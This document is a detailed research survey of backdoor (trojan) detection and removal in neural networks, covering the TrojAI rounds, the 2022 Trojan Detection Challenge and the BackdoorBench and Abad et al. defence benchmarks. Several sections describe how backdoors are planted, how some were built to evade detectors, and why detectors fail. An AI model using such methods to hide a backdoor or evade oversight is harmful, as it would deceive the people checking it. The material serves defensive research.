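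Purdue's success came from its detector ODSCAN, which relied on strong assumptions about the trigger. Its search could vary a patch's shape but produced only polygons, which excluded whole-image triggers. This restriction made the search more precise, which matters when a model has been trained to respond only to one exact patch. It also made the search much faster. In the August round, where the limit was ten minutes, existing methods such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours per model, while ODSCAN needed a few hundred seconds. On 594 models from the two rounds, ODSCAN classified 94% correctly, compared with 61% for six older methods adapted to the task.

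The assumption that triggers are patches was reasonable for object detectors, which mostly look for things in physical scenes, where a patch is the most practical trigger. Still, it built the benchmark's choice of trigger into ODSCAN. ODSCAN's score does not measure how well it detects whole-image triggers, and neither the leaderboard nor the 594 models could have revealed this limitation.

### False alarms

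Natural trojans, which are accidental trigger-like weaknesses in clean models, were a particular problem in the second round, before NIST began using adversarial training. When a detector finds a small pattern that changes a model's output, it has to distinguish a planted trigger from a strong feature of the target class.

The Purdue team designed Ex-Ray to make this distinction. Suppose two people, Alex and Brian, differ only in their noses. Putting Brian's nose on Alex's photograph makes a model recognise Alex as Brian, and the reverse also works. This is a real difference between the classes, so a detector should not treat the nose as a backdoor. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest set of neurons for which swapping activations between images of two classes also swaps the model's answers. It then finds the set of neurons that accounts for the suspected trigger's effect. If the two sets largely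 overlap, Ex-Ray classifies the trigger as natural.

Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of ABS by 17% to 41%, of Neural Cleanse by 25%, and of an SRI detector by 2% to 15%. Some of the errors of these older methods were therefore clean models wrongly flagged as backdoored, which better patch recovery alone would not have fixed.

To find out how common the problem was, Reese and colleagues looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misclassified.

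| Round | Clean test models | Misclassified by at least half |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 50 | 7 |
| August 2020 | 72 | 2 |
| December 2020 | 144 | 11 |
| February 2021 | 144 | 6 |
| September 2022 | 108 | 1 |

The polygon-only round had the largest share, 14%, but with 50 clean models this could be chance. The August 2020 figure is surprisingly low for a round with a reputation for false alarms. The count includes only each team's best entry and excludes any false alarm shared by fewer than half of the teams. By the time they made their best entries, the teams may also have learned to filter out many natural triggers.

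These figures do not show that false alarms became rarer after NIST introduced adversarial training in December 2020. In February 2021, the clean models that most teams misclassified had usually had stronger adversarial training than the others. Adversarial training strength was the only setting that passed the researchers' significance test. They tested many settings separately, so one could have passed by chance, but they found a similar pattern in a text round. Reese and colleagues suggest that adversarial training might make clean models harder to classify, but stress that they have not established the cause. Many clean models with strong adversarial training were not widely misclassified.

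The researchers also tried to measure natural trojans directly by searching for patches that would fool the September 2022 models. They put patches of three sizes either on the traffic sign or in the background, and repeated each search from five random starting points. The small patches on signs covered 5% to 15% of the sign, like NIST's polygons. Large patches in the background fooled both clean and backdoored models, probably because the models treated the patch as the main sign. Black patches and random noise in the background had no effect, so the pattern mattered as well as the size.

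When the search used small patches on signs, only backdoored models had a noticeable group of patches with very high success rates. In many of these cases, the search had rediscovered the planted trigger. Among the successful patches for a class that had a planted trigger, 73% made the model assign images to the same class as that trigger did. Most looked like the original polygon, but one reproduced the effect of a filter. A small patch can therefore sometimes work in place of a whole-image trigger, as Neural Cleanse's results on warps had suggested.

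After the researchers excluded patches that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger, clean and backdoored models gave similar results. None of the remaining small patches on signs had a success rate above 80%, while NIST's own triggers worked almost every time. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural trojans were a weaker kind of flaw and did not seem to distort the programme's scores.

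That conclusion is convincing for September 2022, when there was only one clean model that most teams wrongly flagged. It is much less certain for the early rounds, which had more trouble with false alarms and where the researchers did not run this test. A patch that works on 60% of images is weaker than NIST's triggers, but a detector that searches for small patterns with a lower threshold could still mistake it for a backdoor.

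## The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022

TrojAI's detectors depended heavily on labelled example models from the same round. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022, supplied similar examples, but half the backdoored networks in its detection track had blended triggers rather than patches. A detector that recognised every patch and guessed on the rest would have had an AUROC of about 75%. The winner's was 99.98%, so easy patches alone cannot explain the result. The example networks may explain much of it, because the organisers made them in the same way as the test networks.

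### The networks and the tasks

Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues set up the competition to learn how hard it is to detect a backdoor that someone has tried to hide. In *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023), they note that recent detectors often exceeded an AUROC of 90% on existing attacks, while proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues suggested that attackers could make backdoors much harder to find. On the competition's website, Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), the organisers call backdoors the closest modern analogue to an AI system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to escape human control. The prizes totalled $50,000, and 70 teams submitted entries.

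The organisers trained 3,000 networks for the detection track and divided them equally into training, validation and test sets. They used four image sets common in papers on backdoor detection: MNIST digits, the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs, and German traffic signs. To cover a range of architectures, they trained small convolutional networks on the digits, wide residual networks on the photographs and vision transformers on the signs. They left out text models because nobody had yet explored hard-to-detect backdoors in them.

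Half the networks had backdoors, split evenly between patch triggers and blended triggers. Each test set of 1,000 networks included about 62 with each type of trigger for each image set. The patches were rectangles of random black and white pixels, with a different size and position for each network. The blended triggers were random noise mixed into the whole image. The organisers modified both of these well-known attacks to make them harder to detect.

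Every backdoor was all-to-one, with a randomly chosen target class. Neural Cleanse was designed for this case, and detectors do not need the search through pairs of classes that slowed entrants in TrojAI.

Two other tracks used only backdoored networks. In target label prediction, teams had to name the class that the network assigned to images with the trigger, and half the triggers were again patches. In trigger synthesis, teams had to mark the pixels that the trigger covered, and all the triggers were patches. Blended triggers cover the entire image, so the correct answer would have been the same for every network with one.

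The organisers trained 8,000 networks in total, 6,000 of them with backdoors. About 4,000 of the backdoored networks had patch triggers and 2,000 had blended ones. Patch triggers were the majority across the whole competition only because of the synthesis track.

Teams could not train extra networks, since this would have favoured those with more computing power. They could use as many clean images as they liked, and the organisers write in the *FAQ* that they do not consider limits on clean images very realistic. Each team had five attempts at the test set, which left little room for tuning a detector by trial and error.

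### Near-perfect detection

The table compares the best entry for each task with the organisers' three baseline detectors. The final round tested detection again, on digit-classification networks with backdoors that one of the teams had designed to evade detectors.

| Task | Measure | Best entry | Neural Cleanse | ABS | MNTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | AUROC | 99.98% | 73.7% | 62.9% | 63.4% |
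| Target label prediction | Accuracy | 98.6% | 55.7% | 41.6% | 28.6% |
| Trigger synthesis | Overlap with the true patch | 28.4% | 6.6% | – | 5.5% |
| Final round | AUROC | 100% | 60.3% | 49.0% | 49.8% |

The detection test set had 500 backdoored and 500 clean networks, which makes 250,000 pairs of one backdoored and one clean network. An AUROC of 99.98% means the winner rated the clean network as more likely to be backdoored in only about 50 of them. The teams in second and third place scored 99.96% and 99.5%, so the winner's score was not an outlier.

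The baselines' scores are less certain. In the forum thread *Primary Round Concluded* (2022), Mazeika explained that the organisers had written their own version of Neural Cleanse and adapted ABS to the competition's networks, but had not yet asked the original designers to check either one. Scores could also vary a lot between sets of networks. MNTD's AUROC was nine points lower on the second validation set than on the first, which it replaced, a drop that Mazeika (2022) attributed to random variation in the attacks in *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set*. These doubts affect comparisons among the baselines much more than the 26-point gap between Neural Cleanse and the winner.

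### Blended triggers were not the hard part

Mazeika and colleagues do not report separate scores for patch and blended triggers. Neural Cleanse's 73.7% is close to the 75% expected from a detector that finds every patch and guesses on blended triggers. Its 55.7% accuracy on target labels is also close to the roughly 53% expected from naming the right class for every patch and guessing for every blended trigger. But a detector moderately good at both kinds of trigger could have the same scores. Neural Cleanse also did very badly at locating patches, although it can sometimes identify the target class from a pattern in the wrong place.

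*DeBackdoor* (2025) tests a later detector on the competition's networks and reports results by trigger type. The detector searches each network for a size-limited trigger with a high success rate, rather than learning from labelled networks. Its AUROC was 100% for blended triggers on all four image sets, and it identified the correct target class for every blended backdoor. It performed worse on the digit networks, which the paper attributes to patches as large as 10×10 pixels.

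A 10×10 patch covers 13% of a 28×28 digit image. A trigger search that allows patterns that large can probably also find one that changes the predictions of many clean networks, so the backdoored networks no longer stand out. The same problem limited the size of trigger that Neural Cleanse could detect.

The blended triggers were therefore easier for at least one detector, just as filters were easier than polygons in TrojAI's September 2022 round. They were also all one simple type, fixed random noise over the whole image, so a detector that does well on them might still miss a trigger that warps the image or a pattern that changes from image to image.

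### Backdoors built to evade detectors

In the evasive track, teams took the role of the attacker. The organisers specified a trigger and target class for each of 200 digit-classification networks, and each team had to submit networks in which these backdoors worked at least 97% of the time on average. The organisers then ran three detectors on each team's submission and used the highest AUROC as its score, where lower was better.

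Detection scores were 94.1% for ordinary backdoors, 73.9% for the organisers' own harder versions, and 49.3%, 52.6% and 54.2% for the best three entries. The organisers trained one of the three detectors, MNTD, on the submitted networks themselves, and it still did no better than chance. Mazeika and colleagues believe that nobody had completely fooled MNTD under these conditions before.

The scoring mistakenly rewarded teams for pushing a detector's AUROC below 50%. A detector with an AUROC of 20% ranks the clean network higher in 80% of pairs, so reversing its scores gives an AUROC of 80%. The hardest backdoor to detect is one that holds the AUROC at 50%. The flaw affected the two detectors that were not trained on the submissions, one based on accuracy and the other on how a network responds to random triggers. Mazeika and colleagues report that the winning entries still beat the organisers'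 own backdoors after allowing for this flaw, but the order of the top three means little.

For the final round, the organisers used the method of the second-placed team, NJUST, to make 1,000 digit-recognition networks, half of them backdoored. Three existing detectors, Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD, scored AUROCs between 49% and 60%. Two teams reached 100%, and the winner of the detection track, a team from the trading firm Exness, scored 99.7%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that evading existing detectors gives little assurance that a backdoor will evade new ones.

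### Why finding the trigger was harder

The organisers scored trigger synthesis by intersection over union (IoU), which compares the set of pixels $P$ that a team marked with the set $T$ that the patch really covered:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|P\cap T|}{|P\cup T|}$$

IoU is 100% for a perfect match and 0% if the two regions do not overlap. If the real patch is a 6×6 square and a team marks a square of the same size two pixels too far right and two too low, the squares share 4×4 = 16 pixels and together cover 36 + 36 − 16 = 56. The IoU is then 29%, about the same as the winner's average of 28.4%. IoU is a strict measure, so a score of 28.4% can mean that a team found roughly the right place. The winning team's marked regions usually overlapped the real patch, while MNTD's often missed it entirely.

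Teams did much worse at trigger synthesis than at detection. A detector only has to classify each network as clean or backdoored, so it can use any consistent difference between the two kinds. It can be nearly perfect without using any information about the patch's position or shape, which synthesis must recover.

For example, Mazeika and colleagues describe how the Exness team computed simple summary statistics of each layer's parameters, joined them into one list per network and trained simple regression models on the lists. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024), which re-tests the approach on text models, names the statistics as the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation. A five-layer network would therefore be summarized by 25 numbers. These may show that a layer's weights are unusual, but not which part of an image the network responds to.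 In the synthesis track, where such summaries are of little use, the Exness team's IoU was 11.1%.

Target labels were an intermediate case. The 98.6% accuracy shows that the networks contained plenty of evidence about the backdoor's effect. A team only had to choose among 10, 43 or 100 classes and could compare them within one network. Teams used trigger inversion more in these tracks. The PurdueRutgers team, for example, combined K-Arm with another search method and came second in both tracks.

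A search can also recover a pattern that works but is in the wrong place, as Neural Cleanse did on two face-recognition networks. Mazeika and colleagues think this was a smaller problem in their competition because they had trained the networks to ignore incorrect triggers. That training makes the IoU scores more meaningful, but it probably made the search harder, since an almost correct patch has little effect on the output and so gives little information about how to improve it.

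Triggers were thus hard to recover, even though every trigger in the track was a rectangular patch, the type most search methods assume. The 99.98% detector is not enough for someone who wants to know what a backdoor does or to filter out inputs that contain its trigger.

### Marks of a backdoor or marks of its maker

Mazeika and colleagues were surprised that detectors based on parameters did so well. They suggest that it may be hard to insert a backdoor without changing the parameters substantially, "which is good news for defenders". MNTD, which also had labelled examples but uses only a network's outputs, scored 63.4%. The backdoored networks evidently resembled clean ones in their outputs on MNTD's queries, but not in their weights.

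The weights could also differ for a reason unrelated to the backdoor. The organisers made each backdoored network by training a clean one further, and the clean networks apparently did not go through this second stage. Suppose the extra training always raised the spread of the weights in one layer by 1%, with or without a trigger in the data. A detector could then separate the competition's networks by that spread alone, but it would also wrongly flag any clean network that had been trained a little longer.

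Soon after the validation phase opened, a participant found a loophole in the networks. The organisers replaced the validation set and banned features that were "clearly loopholes". One of their examples was the count of processed training batches that some networks stored, which could directly reveal extra training. The rules still allowed any feature derived from the trained parameters, which extra training can also affect.

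The best test would be to give some clean networks the same second stage of training without a trigger and see whether the winning detectors flag them. Mazeika and colleagues do not describe any such networks.

The final round is the competition's strongest evidence that detectors had learned more than how to recognise the organisers' own way of planting backdoors. It used NJUST's method, which was new to the detectors, and the organisers supplied no labelled examples of it. Mazeika (2022), in *Final Round Dataset*, said that this would help to measure how detectors coped with a change in the data. The Exness team's result of 99.7% suggests that they coped very well.

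But the final round still used small digit classifiers, with patch and blended triggers from the same distribution as before. The organisers had already given teams many clean digit networks, so a detector could have learned what those looked like and flagged anything that differed. A buyer who receives one network from an unknown supplier has no such collection to compare it with.

Teams could also learn from the unlabelled networks they had to classify. Pleskov (2022) asked about this during the competition in *Is training on validation set allowed (pseudo labelling)?*, and the organisers changed the rules to allow it explicitly. In pseudo-labelling, a detector classifies the unlabelled networks and is then trained on its own predictions. Teams could also group the networks by similarity. The 500 clean and 500 backdoored networks were made by two consistent procedures, so the groups might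 be easy to separate even without knowing beforehand what a backdoor looked like. It is unclear how much these methods contributed to the 100% scores.

Most winning entries also used different techniques for different image sets and architectures. The simple layer statistics worked well on digits and both sets of photographs. *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022) describes three separate solutions that the Exness team developed over four months. The 99.98% score therefore comes from a detector built for these four groups of networks.

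### Tests on other networks

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested a close relative of the winning method: the linear weight classifier that did so well in TrojAI's September 2022 round. Sorting the weights by size raised the classifier's AUROC on the competition's CIFAR-10 networks from 71% to 100%, and also improved results on digits and traffic signs. This helps to explain why the Exness team's statistics worked. Reordering a layer's neurons doesn't change the maximum or mean of its weights, so the statistics avoid the alignment problem that sorting solves.

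Huster and colleagues also checked whether such a detector works on a type of trigger it wasn't trained on. They trained 400 networks on Fashion MNIST, which consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Some had a checkerboard trigger, which makes a small total change to the image, and others had a watermark trigger, which changes no pixel by much. They trained the detector on clean networks and networks with one type of trigger, then tested it on different clean networks and networks with the other type.

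| Trigger in training | Trigger in test | AUROC, fully connected networks | AUROC, convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Checkerboard | 83% | 97% |
| Checkerboard | Watermark | 100% | 99% |

These results support the idea that different triggers change the weights in similar ways. An earlier survey, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, also reports that MNTD and Kolouri's method worked on various trigger patterns that were not in their training sets. The Fashion MNIST test used a new trigger, but the same researchers had trained all the networks on the same data, so the detector could still have relied on other features of their procedure.

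In TrojAI's February 2023 round, the training and test models differed in their distributions as well as their triggers, and the classifier did little better than chance. Huster and colleagues conclude that their method is sensitive to major changes in either the clean or the backdoored models. It did well in several other TrojAI rounds, but they trained a new classifier on each round's labelled models. Those results show that the training method works on many kinds of network, but not that an already trained classifier works on networks from a new source.

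It is also unclear what the marks are. Huster and colleagues found that the average size of the weights was useless for telling clean from backdoored models in TrojAI's September 2022 round, so the marks are not simply larger weights. A classifier that used the size of the weights in each layer separately was right 64% of the time, but the researchers had no strong explanation for why. Without one, it is difficult to predict whether the same marks will appear in networks that someone else has trained.

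Huster and colleagues' classifier generally needed about 50 labelled networks of the same architecture, though 20 were enough for Fashion MNIST. The 2022 competition supplied 250 for each image set. A defender could train 50 small digit classifiers with fairly little compute, but not 50 large models. They add that a backdoor may be fundamentally hard to find in the weights of a network with much more capacity than its task requires.

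Scores were lower in the Rayan AI Contest, a later competition that tested detectors on several types of backdoor in image classifiers. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025), the second-placed team's report, gives accuracies of 79% for the winner and 78% for the team's own method, which needed no prior information about the attack. The tenth-placed team scored 65%. Unfamiliar backdoors may not account for the whole difference from 99.98%, because accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on choosing a good cut-off, and detectors had only one minute per network. NIST warns that scores on the TrojAI leaderboard apply only to the dataset tested and do not measure a detector's general quality. The same caution applies to the 2022 challenge, where even the final round used networks from the same organisers.

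## How defences fare when the trigger changes

The competitions changed triggers, networks and training procedures together, so their scores cannot isolate the effect of the trigger. Running the same defences against many attacks on the same data isolates it better. BackdoorBench and the experiments by Abad and colleagues both did this, and both found that some common defences remove a plain patch more easily than certain other triggers. But changing the dataset, the network or one setting of the defence often changed the results just as much, and some defences failed against the patch itself.

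### A grid of attacks and defences

The first edition of BackdoorBench (Wu et al., 2022) combines eight attacks with ten defence settings (nine defences and no defence), five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, four image datasets and five network architectures. This gives 8 × 10 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 8,000 combinations, 800 of them without a defence. The paper sometimes gives the total as "up to 8,000", which is more accurate because some combinations are impossible. For example, a clean-label attack can poison only images of the target class, and each CIFAR-100 class makes up 1% of the training set, so the attack cannot reach a 5% poisoning rate.

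The 2024 edition pairs 12 attacks with 16 defences at the same five rates, on four image sets and four architectures. The full grid would have 15,360 combinations, not counting undefended runs, and Wu and colleagues report 11,492, about three quarters of that.

Of the benchmark's eight original attacks, three use patches (BadNets, the label-consistent attack and Input-aware, whose patch differs from image to image) and five change the whole image. A defence that handled only patches would therefore do badly on most of the benchmark.

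The grid mostly tests removal, however. Of the nine original defences, only Neural Cleanse tests whether a model has a backdoor, and only two of the 32 in the later toolkit do. The main scores are clean accuracy, ASR and robust accuracy before and after a defence. They are measured on models known to have backdoors, so they do not measure how well a detector separates backdoored models from clean ones, which was the task in TrojAI.

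TrojanZoo, which came before BackdoorBench, had eight attacks and 14 defences by Wu and colleagues' count. Its analysis covered how a trigger's size and transparency affect the attack. BackdoorBench mostly keeps one version of each trigger and varies the data, the network and the poisoning rate.

Switching attacks in this grid can change more than the trigger. The Input-aware and WaNet attackers control the training process, while the BadNets attacker only supplies data. SIG and the label-consistent attack leave the labels correct. The cleanest comparison is between BadNets and Blended, because both alter and relabel some training images and differ only in the trigger.

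### A patch against a blended picture

To compare defences with a single number, Wu and colleagues use the defence effectiveness rate (DER):

$$\text{DER}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1+a-c)$$

Here $a$ is the fall in ASR after the defence and $c$ is the fall in clean accuracy, each set to zero if the figure rose. A defence that changes neither figure scores 0.5. A defence that cuts ASR from 98% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 91% scores (1 + 0.93 − 0.02)/2 = 0.955.

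Most defences had a high DER against BadNets when tested on PreAct-ResNet18, a standard residual network, at 5% poisoning. Against Blended, most had a low DER on all four image sets. Wu and colleagues conclude that BadNets is easy to eliminate and that Blended, although just as old, is still a strong test. This is good evidence that a defence tested only on BadNets will seem more effective than it is.

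It is less clear that covering the whole image is what makes Blended hard. The supplement to the first edition gives the ASR of both attacks on CIFAR-10 before any defence:

| Poisoning rate | BadNets (3×3 white square) | Blended (Hello Kitty at 20% opacity) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 56.1% |
| 0.5% | 50.1% | 93.3% |
| 1% | 74.7% | 94.9% |
| 5% | 88.7% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 95.0% | 99.9% |

Blended is the stronger attack at every poisoning rate, so the defences may do worse against it because the network has learned the backdoor more thoroughly. A fairer test would use a patch and a blended picture that have the same attack success rate before the defence is applied.

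Results for patches of different sizes count against this explanation, though. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) deletes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights. At 10% poisoning, it reduced the ASR of a single white pixel from 64.6% to 38.1%, that of the default 3×3 square from 95.0% to 8.1%, and that of a 5×5 square from 97.9% to 6.3%. As Wu and colleagues also note, the stronger patches were easier to remove. If the same were true of blended pictures, Blended's strength would make it easier to remove.

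Results also vary widely among these patches. ANP would have looked much worse in a benchmark with a one-pixel patch than in one with a 3×3 patch, although both would list the attack as BadNets.

### Six attacks on one transformer

Wu and colleagues also tested three defences on a downloaded vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Fine-tuning, as a defence, continues training on a small set of clean images. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) relies on networks learning poisoned images faster than clean ones. It sets aside the images with the lowest losses early in training, then trains the network to do badly on them. The table gives the ASR at 10% poisoning, with clean accuracy in brackets.

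| Attack | Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning | Neural Cleanse | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 94% (95%) | 9% (42%) | 11% (36%) | 0% (10%) |
| Label-consistent | Patch, correct labels | 100% (87%) | 16% (33%) | 11% (41%) | 100% (87%) |
| Input-aware | Patch that varies between images | 96% (92%) | 25% (90%) | 8% (43%) | 93% (97%) |
| Blended | Faint fixed picture | 100% (96%) | 7% (41%) | 4% (45%) | 100% (97%) |
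| SIG | Faint waves, correct labels | 93% (87%) | 1% (44%) | 93% (87%) | 86% (88%) |
| SSBA | Noise hidden differently in each image | 98% (96%) | 8% (45%) | 8% (46%) | 98% (97%) |

ABL did not usefully stop any of the six attacks. It left five of them with an ASR of 86% or more. It cut the ASR of BadNets to 0%, but left the network useless as a classifier, with a DER of only 0.55. The network classified 10.00% of clean images correctly, no better than guessing among ten classes, and 11.11% of triggered ones. It would get exactly these scores by assigning every image to one class other than the target. ASR alone would wrongly suggest that ABL is a defence that works only on simple patches.

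The SIG network's results were the same to two decimal places before and after Neural Cleanse. Since Neural Cleanse repairs only networks it has flagged, it presumably missed this backdoor. It changed the other five networks, including those with Blended and SSBA triggers, so its search for a small mask flagged some networks with whole-image triggers. However, Wu and colleagues did not run it on a clean transformer, which it might also have flagged.

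SSBA may also be less specific to each image than its description suggests. The attacker hides a string in every image, and Wu and colleagues found that other strings of the same length were also likely to activate the backdoor. The network had apparently learned to recognise something the hidden strings have in common. A detector could therefore find patterns other than the attacker's exact trigger.

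In most cases where fine-tuning or Neural Cleanse produces a low ASR, the network also loses about half its accuracy. Wu and colleagues suggest that transformers may need their own defences, but their experiment cannot show whether the architecture or the tuning caused the loss. They used the same settings as for their other networks, and a lower learning rate or some other adjustment might have saved much of the accuracy.

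Wu and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 87% for the two clean-label attacks, and the poisoning rate may explain why it is so low. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so poisoning 10% of the training set with correctly labelled images uses up the whole target class, and the network sees no clean images of that class in training. If it misclassified every test image of that class and did as well as an unpoisoned network on the rest, its accuracy would be 0.9 × 96.6% = 86.9%. A user who checked accuracy class by class would notice immediately, so using the same poisoning rate for all attacks makes these otherwise stealthy attacks conspicuous.

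### The same trigger on another network

The benchmark's tests of how settings affect results allow a comparison across networks and datasets. The next table gives the attack success rate (ASR) remaining after ABL and ANP are applied at their default settings. The SIG trigger has a slightly lower wave frequency than the benchmark's default.

| Data and network | Attack | No defence | ABL | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
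| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | BadNets | 95.0% | 0.0% | 8.1% |
| | Input-aware | 89.2% | 93.3% | 2.4% |
| | SIG | 97.2% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | BadNets | 95.8% | 90.5% | – |
| | Input-aware | 96.8% | 92.1% | – |
| | SIG | 99.5% | 99.2% | – |
| Traffic signs, PreAct-ResNet18 | BadNets | 94.8% | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| | Input-aware | 97.4% | 68.6% | 0.0% |

On the residual network trained on CIFAR-10, ABL removes the BadNets backdoor completely and keeps clean accuracy at 83%. On VGG-19, an older convolutional network, the same attack still succeeds 90.5% of the time after ABL. Changing the network made as much difference as switching from BadNets to Input-aware. Wu and colleagues give no VGG-19 figures for ANP because it does not suit their version of the network, which lacks batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations.

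The results also do not divide cleanly between patches and whole-image triggers. In the residual network, ABL removed SIG's whole-image backdoor as thoroughly as the BadNets patch backdoor, though clean accuracy fell to 57%. It failed against Input-aware, which uses a patch. That test is somewhat artificial, because Input-aware is meant for an attacker who controls training, while ABL requires the defender to control it. ANP, which works on trained networks, did better against Input-aware than against BadNets on both datasets.

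Changing a single setting can also reverse the conclusion about whether a defence works. ANP uses a threshold to decide which neurons to delete. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 cut the ASR of the BadNets patch on traffic signs from 16.5% to 0.1%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one point. On CIFAR-10, the same change cut the ASR of the one-pixel patch from 38.1% to 9.1%. Wu and colleagues chose not to tune each defence for each attack, because a defender would not know which attack to tune for. This is reasonable, but it means that some differences between triggers in the grid reflect how well one fixed setting suited each trigger.

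Raising the poisoning rate made most attacks stronger when there was no defence, but past a certain rate several defences removed the backdoor more easily. In the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10, none of the 500 images that ABL set aside were poisoned at a 5% poisoning rate, while all 500 were at 10%. Fine-tuning also changed the network much more at 10%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the network's worse fit to clean data, which left more for fine-tuning to correct. The network classified 92% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly at 10%, compared with 99% at 5%. For this attack, the worse fit may largely reflect the loss of the whole target class, in which case it would not apply to BadNets or Blended.

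BadNets, SSBA, WaNet and the label-consistent attack all failed to plant a backdoor reliably in EfficientNet-B3. Wu and colleagues trained their networks from scratch without the usual aids, and EfficientNet-B3 reached only 65% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. When an attack is unreliable even without a defence, a low ASR after a defence is weak evidence that the defence worked.

Most defences did worse on larger datasets. DER was much lower on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on the three smaller datasets. The BadNets patch was also larger on Tiny ImageNet, so the trigger changed along with the dataset.

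### Re-tests with default settings

Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 published defences. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes), and trained three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer. They tested poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and included runs with no poisoning to see how the defences affect a clean model. They ran every defence with the default settings in its designers' code, which they consider the only fair approach, but they accept that this probably made several defences look worse than they are.

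They used five attacks: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus. AdvDoor's trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern optimised to change a network's answer on many different images. Narcissus is a clean-label attack whose trigger they classify as sample-specific. The table gives each attack's ASR without any defence, averaged over the four architectures.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
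|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 98% | 81% |
| Blended | 100% | 59% | 88% |
| WaNet | 78% | 43% | 54% |
| AdvDoor | 4% | 99% | 0% |
| Narcissus | 0% | 69% | 1% |

The attacks' success rates before any defence limit what the experiments can show. AdvDoor and Narcissus worked only on CIFAR-100, so the other datasets cannot test defences against them. On CIFAR-100, BadNets started at 98% and WaNet at 43%. If a defence did nothing, a reader who saw only the final success rates would wrongly conclude that WaNet's warp was easier to stop than BadNets' patch. Blended, a strong attack in BackdoorBench, reached only 37% to 51% on the three convolutional networks here, but 99% on the transformer.

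### Where the trigger mattered

The trigger's effect was clearest on CIFAR-100. Two defences, neural attention distillation (NAD) and PDB, reduced the ASR of localised and additive triggers to 1% or less while keeping clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean images, then trains the original to imitate the copy's internal responses. PDB has the defender plant a defensive backdoor during training.

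Averaged over all attacks, the same two defences left an ASR of between 20% and 37%, depending on the poisoning rate, so some other triggers must have survived much better. Narcissus was one of them, but it could not run at 5% poisoning, because an entire CIFAR-100 class is only 1% of the data. At 5% poisoning, the average ASR was still 20.5% after NAD and 22.0% after PDB, so at least one of the remaining attacks must also have succeeded fairly often.

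Narcissus was the hardest trigger to suppress without ruining the network. AIBD, a defence based on adversarial examples, and Metasift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the training data, achieved the lowest ASRs, but clean accuracy fell to single digits. Trap and Replace, which tries to confine the backdoor to one part of the network and then replace that part, left an ASR of about 22% and clean accuracy of 53%. Without a defence, ASR averaged 69% and clean accuracy 80%.

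The runs on unpoisoned data suggest that these defences damaged the networks whatever the trigger was. With no attack, AIBD had an average accuracy of 3.6% on CIFAR-100, Metasift 12.6%, and Trap and Replace 55.3%. The experiment therefore shows that no defence dealt well with Narcissus at its default settings, but not that Narcissus caused the loss of accuracy.

Unlike BadNets, Narcissus also uses correct labels and an optimised trigger, and on CIFAR-100 it can poison at most 1% of the data, while BadNets went up to 20%. Any of these differences could help it survive defences. A patch with correct labels at the same poisoning rate would have been a useful control, although it might not have planted a backdoor at all, as Turner and colleagues found with plain stamping.

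### Where something else mattered more

The clustering defence had almost no effect on BadNets on CIFAR-100, leaving an attack success rate (ASR) of 93.8%, compared with an undefended average of 98%. Spectral Signatures, which looks for poisoned images by their unusual internal features, was also weak against heavy poisoning. With this defence, the average ASR across the attacks rose from 41% at a 0.5% poisoning rate to 95% at 20%.

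On MNIST, the choice between BadNets, Blended and WaNet made little difference. NAD and PDB reduced the ASR of all three to roughly 10% to 18% and kept accuracy above 92%. A researcher who tested these defences only on MNIST would have been misled more by the choice of dataset than by the choice of trigger.

On ImageNet, most defences failed regardless of the trigger. Only Metasift worked, keeping average ASR at or below 0.7% against BadNets, Blended and WaNet with about 71% accuracy. NAD, one of the best defences on the smaller datasets, reduced accuracy to 0.1%, the chance level for 1,000 classes, even on unpoisoned data. Its ASR of around 50% is nearly meaningless, because a network that gives every image the same label has an ASR of 100% if that label is the target and 0% otherwise. PDB could not finish within ten hours.

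Metasift did worse on small images than on large ones, the opposite of what is usually expected of a defence. On CIFAR-100, it severely reduced accuracy and still left an average ASR of 68% at the highest poisoning rate. Its default settings probably suit ImageNet much better than CIFAR-100, in which case tuning could completely change its ranking.

Architecture had a large effect too. Against the same attack on CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace left an ASR of about 7% on DenseNet-121 and about 51% on the transformer, so the choice of architecture alone could make the defence look excellent or poor.

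To measure how much a defence depends on the dataset, Abad and colleagues computed the average distance of its ASRs from their mean across datasets, with everything else fixed. If a defence left ASRs of 5%, 20% and 80%, for instance, the mean would be 35%, the distances 30, 15 and 45 points, and the score 30. Most defences varied a lot. Only Trap and Replace, I-BAU (a fine-tuning method) and PDB had scores near zero, but the first two lost most or all of their accuracy on ImageNet, and PDB did not work there. The score does not include accuracy, so a defence that consistently breaks the network can also score near zero.

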